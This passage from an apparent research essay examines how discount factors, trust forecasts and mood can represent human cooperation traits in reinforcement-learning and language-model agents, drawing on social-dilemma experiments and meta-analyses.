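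Artificial agents should show a similar difference. Under the weighted SVO formula, an agent with an angle above 18.4° cooperates even in a single round of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Only agents below that angle need future rewards to make cooperation worthwhile. Raising the discount factor should therefore change the behaviour of the most selfish agents the most.

Individualists who expected ten rounds also said they cared more about the joint outcome than those who expected one round. This result is harder to model. They may have been describing a selfish strategy in flattering terms, but if their goals really changed, an agent with a fixed reward function would not reproduce the change.

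### The discount factor in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The best theoretical case for the mapping comes from repeated games. Suppose that two selfish players repeat the standard Prisoner's Dilemma with no fixed end. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A player who always cooperates earns 3 in every round, for a total of

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3 / (1 − γ)

A player who defects earns 4 once, and then 1 in every later round:

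4 + γ + γ² + … = 4 + γ / (1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good when

3 / (1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ / (1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3γ, so γ must be at least 1/3. Defecting gains one point now and loses two points in every later round. At a discount factor of 1/3, those later losses add up to exactly one point after discounting. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R) / (T − P).

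This result supports a weaker mapping than it may seem to. Once γ is above 1/3, raising it further gives the player no new reason to change its choice, so theory predicts the same behaviour at 0.4 and 0.99. A γ above 1/3 also makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Mutual defection remains stable at every discount factor, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with someone who will always defect.

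Ordinary discounting also can't explain why some people cooperate more than others within a single laboratory session. At the typical rate in Kölle and Lauer's study, a payment an hour away keeps more than 99.99% of its value. Practically every participant's discount factor is far above the threshold of 1/3. If CFC scores predict cooperation in a game that ends and pays out the same afternoon, something other than the discounting of money must explain it.

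Researchers have therefore varied the importance of later rounds in other ways. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó ended repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas at random and found that the prospect of further rounds reduced opportunism, closely matching theory. The chance of another round has the same mathematical role as the discount factor, but people do not treat the two alike.

*The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation* (Kim, 2023) comes closer to changing the discount factor itself. Participants made all their decisions in one session but received the payoffs from successive rounds either a week or a month apart. Those paid weekly, for whom the next round's payoff was less heavily discounted, cooperated more. This is the best human evidence for the mapping, because the experiment changed how heavily future payoffs were discounted in a real social dilemma. It shows that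 discounting affects cooperation in repeated games, but not that people with high CFC scores cooperate for this reason.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues trained their agents in a more complicated environment. In Gathering, each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a delay. An agent sees a window 21 squares wide and 16 deep, and chooses among eight actions: moving in four directions, turning left or right, firing a beam and standing still. A game lasts 1,000 steps. Hitting the other player earns no reward, so the only reason to fire the beam is to have more apples to oneself.

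In the first experiment, the researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player stayed out of the game after being hit twice. Agents fired more when apples were scarce or when hits removed a rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed later in training, it almost always rose.

When Leibo and colleagues estimated the payoffs, most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed was a motive for aggression because an aggressive player facing a peaceful one can take all the apples. Fear was also a motive because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive players each get some by taking turns removing each other.

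In Wolfpack, when either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set capture distance receives a reward, which is higher if both are there. Leibo and colleagues measured defection by how often wolves caught the prey alone. Larger rewards for joint captures and a larger capture distance both led to more cooperation. Some pairs found each other and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Depending on the settings, the estimated payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or Chicken.

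The third experiment changed the agents. The standard agent had a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units and learned from a store of its 100,000 most recent moves.

| Change to the agent | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More defection | More defection |
| Larger store of experience (1,000,000 moves) | Less defection | Less defection |
| Larger neural network | More defection | Less defection |

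Leibo and colleagues suggest that a larger store helps because it contains more experience of the other player. In Gathering, agents use this experience to avoid hits, which benefits more from practice than aiming does. In Wolfpack, they use it to learn to hunt together. Agents with larger networks tend to adopt whichever behaviour is harder to learn.

In both games, the discount factor had the opposite effect to what the CFC mapping predicts. More patient agents shot at each other more in Gathering and hunted alone more in Wolfpack.

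### Why patient agents attacked each other

In Gathering, the likely explanation is that aggression is an investment. An agent that stops to shoot collects fewer apples now, and benefits later while its rival is out of the game. A simple example shows how the discount factor affects this choice. Suppose that an attack costs one apple now and gains the attacker an extra 0.2 apples on each of the next ten steps. The gain is worth

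0.2 × (γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰)

With γ at 0.99, this comes to about 1.9 apples, so the agent does better to attack. It does better to keep eating when γ is 0.7, because the value falls to about 0.45 apples. The better choice changes at a γ of about 0.87.

The example also fits the other results in Gathering. If apples are so plentiful that a rival takes nothing the agent could have eaten, the agent gains nothing by removing the rival, and no discount factor makes an attack worthwhile. Leibo and colleagues found that even their more patient agents did not learn to defect when apples were very abundant. If a hit removes the rival for 20 steps instead of ten, the gain rises to about 3.6 apples for the patient agent but hardly changes for the impatient one, so making attacks more effective should mainly encourage patient agents to attack.

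In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains immediately and loses later, so patience discourages defection. The timing is reversed in Gathering, where patience encourages attacks because the attacker loses at first and gains later. Kölle and Lauer found both effects among students. Patient students contributed more than impatient ones when the benefits of contributing were delayed, and less when the costs were delayed.

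The Gathering agents also could not use the strategy that sustains cooperation in the repeated game, which is to cooperate until betrayed and then retaliate forever. Their policies depended only on what was visible at the current step, so an agent could learn to attack in certain situations but had no record of whether its rival had fired earlier. A higher discount factor makes such an agent give more weight to future rewards, but no other agent will reduce those rewards specifically to punish it for defecting.

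The Wolfpack result is more puzzling, because the more patient agents hunted alone more often, even though patience should favour cooperation. A wolf that waits for its partner gives up a smaller reward now for a larger one later. If a lone capture is worth 1 now and a joint one is worth 2 to each wolf ten steps later, waiting is worth 1.81 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.70 at 0.9. Leibo and colleagues explain the effect of discounting only for Gathering.

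The discount factor may also have affected how well the agents learned. With a high discount factor, each correction depends more on the agent's estimate of later rewards, and those estimates are poor early in training. Hunting together is the harder skill in Wolfpack, so it may have suffered most. Researchers could test this by training patient agents for longer or giving them larger networks. If the patient agents then hunted together more than impatient agents did, the original result would reflect a difficulty in learning rather than the incentives in the game.

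Designers mostly choose a discount factor for computational convenience, as Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) point out in *Why wait?*, rather than to represent a psychological trait. Whether a given value is "patient" also depends on how long a step lasts and on the delays in the particular game. At 0.99, a reward about 69 steps away is worth half as much as an immediate one, and 69 steps may be a long time in one game but a single trip across the map in another.

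### Language-model agents told their discount factor

Researchers can set a language-model agent's discount factor by stating it as a number in the instructions. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise their own long-term discounted reward in a donation game. In each round, a donor could pay 1 to give a recipient 5. Players alternated between roles, and no pair met twice. After each decision, the recipient sent a public message about the donor, so the agents could build reputations through gossip.

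If everyone helps only those with a good reputation, a donor gives up 1 point now to receive 5 the next time it is a recipient. Helping is worthwhile when 5γ is at least 1, so γ must be at least 0.2. The standard Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure, but a cooperator gives up 1 point for its partner to gain 3, so the threshold is 1/3.

Zhu and colleagues ran the game with nine agents at discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. The table gives the average share of cooperative decisions over five runs.

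| Model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Seven of the eight models cooperated more at a discount factor of 0.99 than at 0.1, although for Kimi and Gemini the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini came closest to the theory, cooperating almost never below the threshold and very often above it. GPT-4o Mini cooperated almost always, even at 0.1, where the incentive is not to help. LLaMA almost stopped cooperating at 0.5, where the incentive is to help, so the incentive alone does not explain its behaviour.

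Patience made little difference without a way to build a reputation. When Zhu and colleagues removed gossip but left the discount factor at 0.99, six of the eight models never cooperated. Similarly, thinking about the future made Sjåstad's participants more generous only if others could find out who they were.

These agents resemble people who can do a calculation more than people who have a trait. DeepSeek Reasoner's written reasons for its choices compared what it would save immediately by defecting with what it would later lose through a bad reputation, and referred explicitly to the discount factor. Zhu and colleagues also included hints about the game's equilibria in the instructions. Without these hints, most models still cooperated at a discount factor of 0.99, but that test does not show whether they would still have defected at 0.1.

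The discount factor in these instructions also only described a goal, whereas in a deep Q-network it changes how the model learns. The models varied in how well they worked out what that goal required. A model could therefore fail to respond to the discount factor because it reasoned poorly or because it had a general habit of being helpful. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could ask the model which action maximises its discounted reward before letting it play. If it answers correctly but then chooses a different action, poor reasoning is not the explanation.

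### When a higher discount factor can represent CFC

A higher discount factor favours actions whose rewards come later, so it is a reasonable model of consideration of future consequences (CFC) only if the rewards of cooperating come later. They do in a commons dilemma, provided that the agent benefits from its own restraint.

Tannira and Bettencourt's general rule for such decisions is that an agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and collect it when the two become equal. If unpicked apples multiply at 2% per step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 (a discount rate of about 1% per step) should leave them, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 (about 5%) should eat them.

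If other players take 3% of the unpicked apples at each step, the loss has the same effect on a selfish agent as extra discounting. The patient agent's total discount rate rises to about 4%, more than the 2% growth rate, so it should eat the apples too. Someone who watched only its behaviour might think it was impatient, when it was responding sensibly to its neighbours. The same could be true of people who take too much from a shared stock.

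A builder can test the discount factor with two versions of the same game, one that rewards cooperation later and one that rewards defection later. Patient agents should cooperate more than impatient ones in the first version and less in the second. Kölle and Lauer provide human results for comparison, but they measured patience through choices about money, which is not the same as measuring consideration of future consequences.

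The two measures could predict different behaviour when the costs of cooperating are delayed. If CFC is mainly patience, people with high scores should then contribute less than people with low scores, as the patient students did. If it also includes concern for others, that concern should weaken or reverse the difference. An experiment with delayed costs that measured participants' CFC and SVO would show whether a builder can represent CFC with the discount factor alone or should also increase the weight on other players' rewards.

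## Trust as an expectation about the partner

Psychologists and economists have measured three different things under the name of trust. Only one of them is a forecast of what a partner will do, and its obvious counterpart in an agent is p, the probability the agent gives to its partner cooperating.

### A disposition, a forecast and a sum of money

Researchers measure dispositional trust with questionnaires, in which people say how far they agree with statements such as "Most people are basically honest", or whether they think most people can be trusted. They measure a state expectation by asking what the person expects this partner to do in this game, so the answer is very close to p. The third measure, which economists often call trust, is the sum that the first player sends in a trust game.

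That sum depends on more than a forecast. Suppose that a player can keep $10 or hand it over, and gets back $15 from an honest partner and nothing from a dishonest one. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) describe an earlier formula for the chance of honesty at which a player who is neutral about risk would be indifferent:

(safe payoff − bad payoff) / (good payoff − bad payoff)

The break-even probability here is 10/15, or two-thirds. A player who puts the chance at 70% may still keep the money because they dislike risk, while another who puts it at 50% may hand the money over because they don't mind the partner having it.

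*Trust and cooperative behavior* summarises a study in which Sapienza and colleagues found this mixture among 502 University of Chicago students. They asked senders how much they expected back for each amount they could send. The amounts students sent were related to these expectations, but also to their attitudes to risk and to other people's outcomes. The students' answers to a general survey question about trust were related to the expectations. The role of risk is less certain, since Bohnet and Zeckhauser mention two other experiments in which people's choices between gambles did not predict whether they trusted.

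A builder who sets p from the sums people send would therefore build some of their risk aversion and generosity into the forecast. The same problem affects tests of artificial agents, such as *M3-BENCH*, that estimate trust from simple games.

Dispositional trust is also limited because it mostly concerns strangers. Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, argue that the standard survey question and the anonymous trust game both favour a Western idea of trust. In societies where people rely more on lasting relationships, a low score may only mean that they are wary of people they don't know. A builder can allow for this by giving an agent separate starting forecasts for strangers and familiar partners.

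### Separating trust from cooperation

A player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cannot cooperate while showing distrust. *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship* (Yamagishi, Kanazawa et al., 2005) therefore introduces a game with two decisions. It defines an act of trust as voluntarily letting another person's actions affect you more, for better or worse.

By this definition, cooperating in the standard one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma involves no trust, because the partner's move changes a player's payoff by three points whether the player cooperates (3 or 0) or defects (4 or 1). In the Stag Hunt, the partner's move changes a cooperator's payoff by four points and a defector's by only two, so cooperating means depending more on the partner than defecting does.

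In the new game, the payoffs start at T = 30, R = 10, P = −10 and S = −30. From the second round on, each player can raise or lower their own payoffs by a tenth of these amounts before deciding whether to cooperate. In one version, players see their partner's move but not their partner's stakes. Cooperation was higher than in comparable ordinary Prisoner's Dilemmas and sometimes reached about 95%. Players could begin by cooperating at low stakes and raise them once their partner had proved reliable. Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that cooperation leads to trust, not the other way around.

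An agent's choice of stakes is also a useful test because it reveals how likely the agent thinks its partner is to cooperate. Let p be that probability. If an agent cares only about its own payoff in the current round and plans to cooperate, it benefits from higher stakes when 10p − 30(1 − p) is above zero, which requires p to exceed 75%. If it plans to defect, p need only exceed 25%. An experimenter could use these choices to compare agents with people without asking either what they expect.

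### When the forecast changes the choice

Whether p matters depends on what the outcomes are worth to the agent. Using the effective payoffs, which already include any concern for others, cooperating is better when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

The left side is the advantage of cooperating with a cooperator, and the right side is the cost of cooperating with a defector, each multiplied by its probability. If greed and fear are both present, the left side is never positive and the right side is never negative, so no value of p is high enough. If only fear is present, the agent cooperates when p exceeds

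(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

The table applies this to the standard games and the two reward formulas for social value orientation (SVO).

| Agent | Game | Effective greed | Effective fear | Cooperates when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Stag Hunt | −1 | 1 | p exceeds 0.50 |
| Selfish | One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 | Never |
| Target formula, 45°, w = 2 | One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.57 | 2.57 | p exceeds 0.82 |
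| Weighted formula, 45° | One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | −1.41 | −1.41 | Always |

Pruitt and Kimmel's goal-expectation theory says that people cooperate only when they have the goal of cooperating and expect their partner to cooperate too. The target-formula agent behaves this way. The selfish agent lacks the goal in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the weighted agent cooperates without expecting its partner to, which the theory rules out.

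According to Yamagishi and colleagues, Pruitt and Kimmel's review of more than 1,000 studies concluded that lack of trust was a bigger obstacle to cooperation than greed. If so, many people in these studies were closer to the target-formula agent than to the selfish one.

The formula also explains Parks and Hulbert's main result, that high trusters cooperated more than low trusters only when the game contained fear. Removing fear makes P equal to S, which lowers the threshold to zero. Players who feel no greed then have a reason to cooperate even if they think their partner probably won't, so high and low trusters should behave alike.

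But removing fear closed the gap between high and low trusters differently in Parks and Hulbert's two games. It made low trusters cooperate more in the resource dilemma, as the formula predicts, but made high trusters cooperate less in the public goods game. A fixed forecast can't explain the second result, since removing fear never makes cooperating less attractive at a given p. The new payoffs may have changed what high trusters expected of the others. An agent with the same p in every game could not represent such a change.

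### How well trust predicts cooperation

People's expectations of a partner's behaviour (state expectations) predict their own cooperation much better than their general trust in others (dispositional trust) does. Balliet and Van Lange (2012), in *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, pooled 212 results from social dilemmas, 147 on state expectations and 65 on dispositional trust. They left out trust games, partly because the two players have different roles. Cooperation correlated at 0.58 with state expectations and at 0.26 with dispositional trust, which corresponds to about 34% and 7% of the variance.

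The figure for dispositional trust is probably too high. It fell to 0.21 when Balliet and Van Lange corrected for small studies that seemed to be missing. Thielmann and colleagues, who had far more unpublished data, later estimated it at 0.15 for social dilemmas.

These estimates can help a builder decide how strongly an agent's general trust should influence its forecasts. If general trust affected cooperation only through forecasts, the correlation between trust and forecasts would have to be about 0.26 (0.15 / 0.58). The true influence may be weaker, because trusting people also give more in the dictator game, where they have nothing to forecast. Even a correlation of 0.26 is weak, so two agents with the same general trust should often start with quite different forecasts of the same partner.

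The correlation of 0.58 for expectations also needs careful interpretation, because the choice can influence the forecast. People who have decided to defect may justify it by telling themselves that their partner will defect too. Balliet and Van Lange found almost the same correlation whether researchers asked for the forecast before the choice (0.58) or after it (0.55). This is weak evidence against self-justification, because people may decide before they are asked for a forecast.

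Experiments that control the partner's behaviour are more convincing. In a 1975 study by Kuhlman and Marshello, which Pletzer and colleagues describe, prosocials cooperated at a high rate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma unless their partner consistently defected. Individualists cooperated only with a partner who played tit-for-tat, and competitors defected against everyone. The partner's behaviour affected both prosocials and individualists, though individualists may have been responding to incentives more than to trust.

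The correlation between expectations and cooperation was also weaker when groups played against groups (0.43) than when individuals played each other (0.60). It varied between countries, from 0.44 in Singapore to 0.75 in the United Kingdom. A single setting for how strongly an agent's expectations affect its choices will therefore not fit every population.

### Trust matters more when interests conflict

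Balliet and Van Lange also tested whether trust matters more when the players' interests conflict more. Like Thielmann and colleagues, they used the index K, or (R − P) / (T − S), which is low when conflict is strong. Expectations correlated with cooperation at 0.65 in games with a K of 0.33, and at 0.45 in games with a K of 0.50. Their explanation is that when selfishness is very tempting, people ask themselves whether their partner is well-meaning enough to resist. When there is less conflict, other motives, such as making a good impression, have more influence.

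This result applies only to expectations. Balliet and Van Lange had just 25 studies of dispositional trust with a known K and found no significant effect. Thielmann and colleagues found none either. An analysis that combined both kinds of trust found a significant effect, even with controls for payment, group size and other study features, but most of its data concerned expectations.

The target formula produces the opposite of this pattern. The table compares the human results with a population of agents that have a target of 45°, a w of 2, and forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1.

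| T, R, P, S for the agents | K | Correlation in people | Agents' threshold for p | Correlation in agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

In the first game, only 4% of these agents are optimistic enough to cooperate, so differences between the rest have no effect. Raising w narrows the gap between the two games but never reverses it. The formula might do better in a population with varied targets, because agents that care enough to cooperate with anyone would weaken the correlation in the milder game. Until someone shows this, we can say that the target formula reproduces goal-expectation theory but not the effect of conflict.

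Games with the same K can also differ in a way that matters for trust. If R is 3 and P is 1, K is 0.50 both when T is 4 and S is 0 and when T is 5 and S is 1. The first game has one point each of greed and fear, while the second has two points of greed and no fear. Parks and Hulbert's results suggest that general trust should matter in the first game but not in the second. An experiment on agents should therefore vary greed and fear separately rather than rely on K alone.

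### Prosocial people expect more cooperation

SVO and trust are separate parameters in most agents, but they are related in people. Pletzer and colleagues pooled 33 studies with 4,793 participants and found that prosocials expected more cooperation than individualists and competitors did, by 0.405 standard deviations. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, prosocials' average p would be about eight points higher. Individualists and competitors did not differ significantly from each other.

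Pletzer and colleagues then estimated how much of the correlation between SVO and cooperation passes through expectations. The full correlation was 0.317, of which 0.121, or about 38%, passed through expectations. They acknowledge that the data are correlational and that a model with the variables in another order would fit equally well. Still, a builder who changes only an agent's reward weight should expect a smaller effect than the human correlation suggests.

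There are several theories of why SVO and expectations about a partner are related, and they imply different agent designs. One is that people assume others are like themselves. An agent could do the same by using its own policy as its initial model of a stranger. Another, the triangle hypothesis, is that people with selfish goals bring out selfishness in others and so rarely see anything else, while prosocials meet a wider range of behaviour. If that is right, a builder need not add the link by hand, because it should emerge when agents with different SVOs play together and learn from what happens. Pletzer and colleagues' data can't show which theory is correct.

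A strict version of goal-expectation theory holds that only prosocials respond to their expectations. In the ten studies that could test this, expectations correlated with cooperation at 0.684 among prosocials and 0.581 among less prosocial participants, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the less prosocial participants, the correlation was higher in one-shot games (0.650) than in repeated ones (0.439), although each figure comes from only five studies.

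This fits poorly with any model in which individualists are purely selfish, because such players should always defect in a one-shot dilemma. Self-justification may explain part of the correlation. Another possible explanation is that many people classed as individualists care somewhat about others, which the slider test of SVO also suggests.

A third explanation is based on what people expect their partner to do. Nishina asks whether trusting people expect others to be kind in general or to return kindness. Suppose a selfish player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability a if the player cooperates and b if the player defects. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 3a on average and defecting earns 3b + 1, so cooperating is better when a exceeds b by more than 1/3.

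Expecting the partner to reciprocate makes sense if the partner moves second and can see what the player did. In a simultaneous game the player's move can't influence the partner's, but Yamagishi and colleagues cite experiments in which people expected reciprocity even then. An agent with a single probability p that the partner will cooperate can't represent this expectation. It needs a separate forecast for each of its own possible moves, and its builder has to decide whether it should also use both forecasts in simultaneous games, as people mistakenly do.

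### Paying for sanctions

People who don't trust others may still want to cooperate if someone can make cooperation safe. In 1986, Toshio Yamagishi let groups in a public goods game pay for a system that punished low contributors. Without such a system, low trusters cooperated less than high trusters, but they were willing to pay for one. Yamagishi later confirmed the main findings with 48 four-person groups in the United States.

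An agent can reproduce this without a special preference for punishment. Suppose two target-formula agents play the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, and sanctions would make both cooperate and earn 3. An agent certain that its partner will defect expects to earn 1 without sanctions, so it should pay up to 2 for them. An agent certain that its partner will cooperate already expects 3, so it should pay nothing.

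The theory is less successful at explaining differences between societies. Americans in Yamagishi's experiments were more trusting than Japanese participants and cooperated more without sanctions. But the two groups did not differ as predicted in how much they paid for sanctions.

*Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) is a meta-analysis of 83 studies, conducted across 18 societies, in which group members could pay to reduce each other's earnings. This punishment raised contributions more in high-trust societies than in low-trust ones. One explanation is that people in high-trust societies can count on each other to punish free riders, while in low-trust societies punishment may cause anger and people sometimes punish cooperators.

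Both findings can be true, because wanting sanctions is different from responding well to them. In an agent, p covers only what the partner will do in the main game. To model punishment by other players, the agent also needs to predict whom they will punish.

### Learning whom to trust

Once people have played with someone, that partner's behaviour matters more to their trust than any general belief. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) combined 68 studies with 8,285 participants and compared how much people sent a partner in the first and last rounds. The share that the partner returned had by far the strongest influence on the change in the amount sent. Participants learned from their partners' behaviour whether or not those partners belonged to their own social group.

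Earlier information sometimes kept its effect. Telling people about a partner's morality or trustworthiness could change how much they learned. Studies that fit learning models to people's choices disagree about why. Some suggest that people combine their first impression with new evidence. Others find that people learn more from good results than bad ones, or more from results that confirm what they already thought.

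Two agents with different starting values of p will converge if they watch the same partner for long enough, so a Bayesian forecast fits the general pattern as long as the partner's behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's. When it does, a small difference in dispositional trust can become permanent. Suppose two selfish agents play the Stag Hunt repeatedly, choosing the best move for each round. If both start with p at 0.6, they both cooperate, see the other cooperate and become more confident. If both start at 0.4, they both defect, and each confirms the other's low opinion.

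This may be why dispositional trust does not seem to matter less in repeated games. Balliet and Van Lange found that it correlated with cooperation at 0.24 in one-shot dilemmas and 0.30 in repeated ones, which is not a significant difference. The comparison is rough because some of the repeated studies measured only the first round. A builder can test this more cleanly by pairing the same agents first with a partner that follows a fixed script and then with one that learns. The effect of the starting forecast should fade with the scripted partner and may last with the learning one.

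Distrust can also prevent learning, because a player who sends nothing in a trust game usually finds out nothing about the partner. Duncan and colleagues describe a version of the game that avoids this by revealing what the partner would have done. An agent with a low p needs this kind of information or some random exploration to improve its forecast.

### Beliefs and their imitations

Builders have several ways to make an agent act as if it trusted its partner, but only some of them change what the agent expects the partner to do.

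| Implementation | What it changes | Belief about the partner? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior over partner types | The starting value of p | Yes |
| Forgiving update of p | How far p falls after a defection | Yes, but a biased one |
| Reputation score | p for a partner the agent hasn't met | Only if the agent uses it as a forecast |
| Optimistic initial values | The reward the agent first expects from cooperating | No |
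| Forgiving update of action values | How far that expected reward falls after a bad result | No |
| Conditional cooperation | When the agent switches to defecting | No |

A prior over partner types is the closest match to trust. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, for example, built agents that infer whether a partner is in a cooperative or competitive mode. In a simpler version, the agent might assume that cooperative partners cooperate 90% of the time and selfish ones 10%. If it thinks a stranger is 80% likely to be the cooperative type, then p, the probability it assigns to the stranger cooperating, is 0.74. After a single defection, p falls to 0.35. With this prior, a selfish agent that maximises its payoff one round at a time would cooperate once with a constant defector in the Stag Hunt, and never in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

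Optimistic initial values superficially resemble trust. Many learning agents begin with high estimates for actions they haven't tried, which encourages them to explore. Suppose an agent starts by valuing cooperation at 5 and defection at 1, corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error each time, considers only the current reward and makes no random moves. Against a constant defector, cooperating always earns 0, so the agent cooperates for 16 rounds before its estimate for cooperation falls below 1. It does this in both the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma because S and P are the same in each.

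This agent's optimism is about an action, and the agent doesn't have to represent a partner. A builder can show this by replacing the partner with a lottery that has the same payoffs and stated odds. Changing the initial value of cooperating would still change the agent's behaviour, but changing the prior over partner types should have no effect because the odds are already given.

Forgiving learning rules make smaller corrections after bad results than after good ones. If such a rule updates p, the agent's estimate of the probability that its partner will cooperate, it produces a lasting bias. For example, if the partner cooperates half the time and cooperation produces corrections four times as large as defection does for an error of the same size, the estimate will settle around 0.8, where upward and downward corrections balance. This resembles the human tendency to learn more from good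 results. If the same rule instead updates the value of cooperating, the agent merely persists with an action that has brought good results before, whoever or whatever caused them.

Reputation scores can be both forecasts and incentives. In the donation game that Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave to language-model agents, most of the models stopped cooperating when the researchers removed gossip. A donor never gets anything back from the recipient, so it doesn't need to trust them. It benefits because others will hear that it helped.

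Balliet and Van Lange note that Yamagishi calls an expectation based on the other person's self-interest "assurance", and reserves "trust" for an expectation based on their goodwill. An experimenter could test how an agent uses reputation by showing it its partners' records while hiding its own behaviour from future partners. If reputation serves only as an incentive for the agent to cooperate, it should stop cooperating. In a game where the partner's move matters, an agent whose goal is mutual cooperation and who uses reputation to predict a partner's behaviour should still cooperate with partners who have a good record.

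An agent can cooperate conditionally without forecasting what its partner will do. In 2017, Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer described agents that learn a cooperative policy and a selfish one, then choose between them by watching their own rewards. An agent cooperates while it earns about as much as it would with a cooperative partner, and defects if its rewards fall too low. This is useful when the agent can't see what its partner is doing, but it can mistake bad luck for defection. A game with visible moves and partly random rewards should show how this differs from trust. After a run of bad luck with a partner that has cooperated every time, an agent that forecasts from the partner's moves should keep cooperating, while one that watches only its rewards may defect.

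## Mood and emotion as changes in how an agent learns and values outcomes

In human experiments, the effect of negative emotion on cooperation depends on the game, the comparison group and the particular emotion. Leibo and colleagues summarised the human evidence by saying that negative emotions promote cooperation, but the experiments don't support giving an agent a "negative emotion" setting and expecting cooperation to rise with it.

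*Can Sadness Be Good for You?* (Forgas, 2014) describes moods as mild, diffuse and fairly lasting states with no obvious cause, and emotions as stronger, briefer and usually about something definite. For example, the gloom left by a sad film is a mood, while guilt about cheating a partner is an emotion.

### The experiments behind the claim

ABC News' *Happiness Ain't All It's Cracked Up to Be* (2010) describes two of the three experiments by Tan and Forgas. In the first, 45 students took a sham test and received praise or criticism unrelated to their performance. Each student then got ten raffle tickets for an A$20 prize and could share them with a hypothetical other student. In the second, 72 students watched ten minutes of either the comedy *Fawlty Towers* or the bleak film *Angela's Ashes*, then shared with people shown in photographs. Happy students kept more in both experiments. Forgas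 reports that over the second experiment's eight rounds of sharing, happy students became more selfish and sad students became fairer.

These experiments used dictator games, so they don't test behaviour in social dilemmas. They don't test individual differences either, because any student could have been put in either mood group. They also had no neutral group to compare with the happy and sad students, so the whole difference could come from happiness making people more selfish, with sadness having no effect.

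Other dictator games give mixed results. In *Induced Negative Mood Increases Dictator Game Giving*, Pérez-Dueñas, Rivas and colleagues (2018) had 63 people choose eight times between keeping €5 and giving it all up to benefit two others. Halfway through, they showed each person either pleasant or unpleasant pictures. Unpleasant pictures raised the share of altruistic choices from 24% to 70%, while pleasant ones barely changed it (41% to 44%). The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups differed before seeing any pictures, but the group shown unpleasant pictures also chose altruistically much more often than the other group afterwards. The unpleasant pictures raised anxiety, so the result may not apply to sadness.

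Monica Capra found the opposite in 2004: people in a good mood were less selfish in a dictator game than people in a bad mood. According to Lane's 2017 review, *How does happiness relate to economic behaviour?*, Capra's sample was small and the result was significant only at the 10% level. Lane concludes that nobody can yet say how short-term changes in happiness affect selfishness. Long-term happiness may work differently. In one dictator game Lane describes, generous people were happier with their lives in general but no happier at that moment.

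### Mood in social dilemmas

*The Effect of Positive Mood on Cooperation in Repeated Interaction* (Proto, Sgroi and Nazneen, 2017) reports the largest experiment on mood in a social dilemma. In it, 490 students read cheerful or neutral statements while listening to matching music, or in a few sessions watched a film clip, and then played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Students in a good mood cooperated less than those in a neutral mood, whether or not they knew when the game would end and whether or not they could exchange messages first. Their messages also used "I" more often and contained more negative language. The study had no sad group, so it did not test whether a bad mood increases cooperation.

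Results from public goods games suggest the opposite. One experiment in Lane's review found less free-riding among people in a good mood than among those in a bad one, but only when the experimenters presented cooperation as the norm. In another, happy people contributed more than angry people, but happiness may have raised contributions or anger may have lowered them.

A bad mood may also change how people respond to a partner. In a gift-exchange game, a first player makes a gift and a second player decides what to give back. *Your morals might be your moods* reports that second players were more generous after a funny film and more reciprocal after a sad one. First players earned more when their partners were in a bad mood. A single "cooperativeness" setting can't represent both changes, but two parameters can. If an agent returns a + b × gift, a good mood would raise a, its unconditional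 generosity, and a bad mood would raise b, its response to the gift.

Researchers also disagree about why mood matters. Forgas argues that sad people pay more attention to their surroundings, including norms of fairness, while happy people rely on their own preferences. This suggests that sadness should increase the weight an agent gives to norms. But in the public goods experiment, happy people followed the stated norm more closely. Proto and colleagues likewise found that people in a good mood were especially likely to continue cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation.

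Tan and Forgas's own results are hard to reconcile with the norm explanation. According to Lane, the gap between happy and sad dictators was particularly large when the experimenters presented selfishness as the norm. If sad people followed whatever norm they saw, they should have become more selfish and the gap should have narrowed. They may instead have been following a general norm of fairness that they already held. Until experiments settle this, a builder has no good reason to make sadness either increase or decrease an agent's adherence to norms.

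### Guilt, anger, fear and sadness

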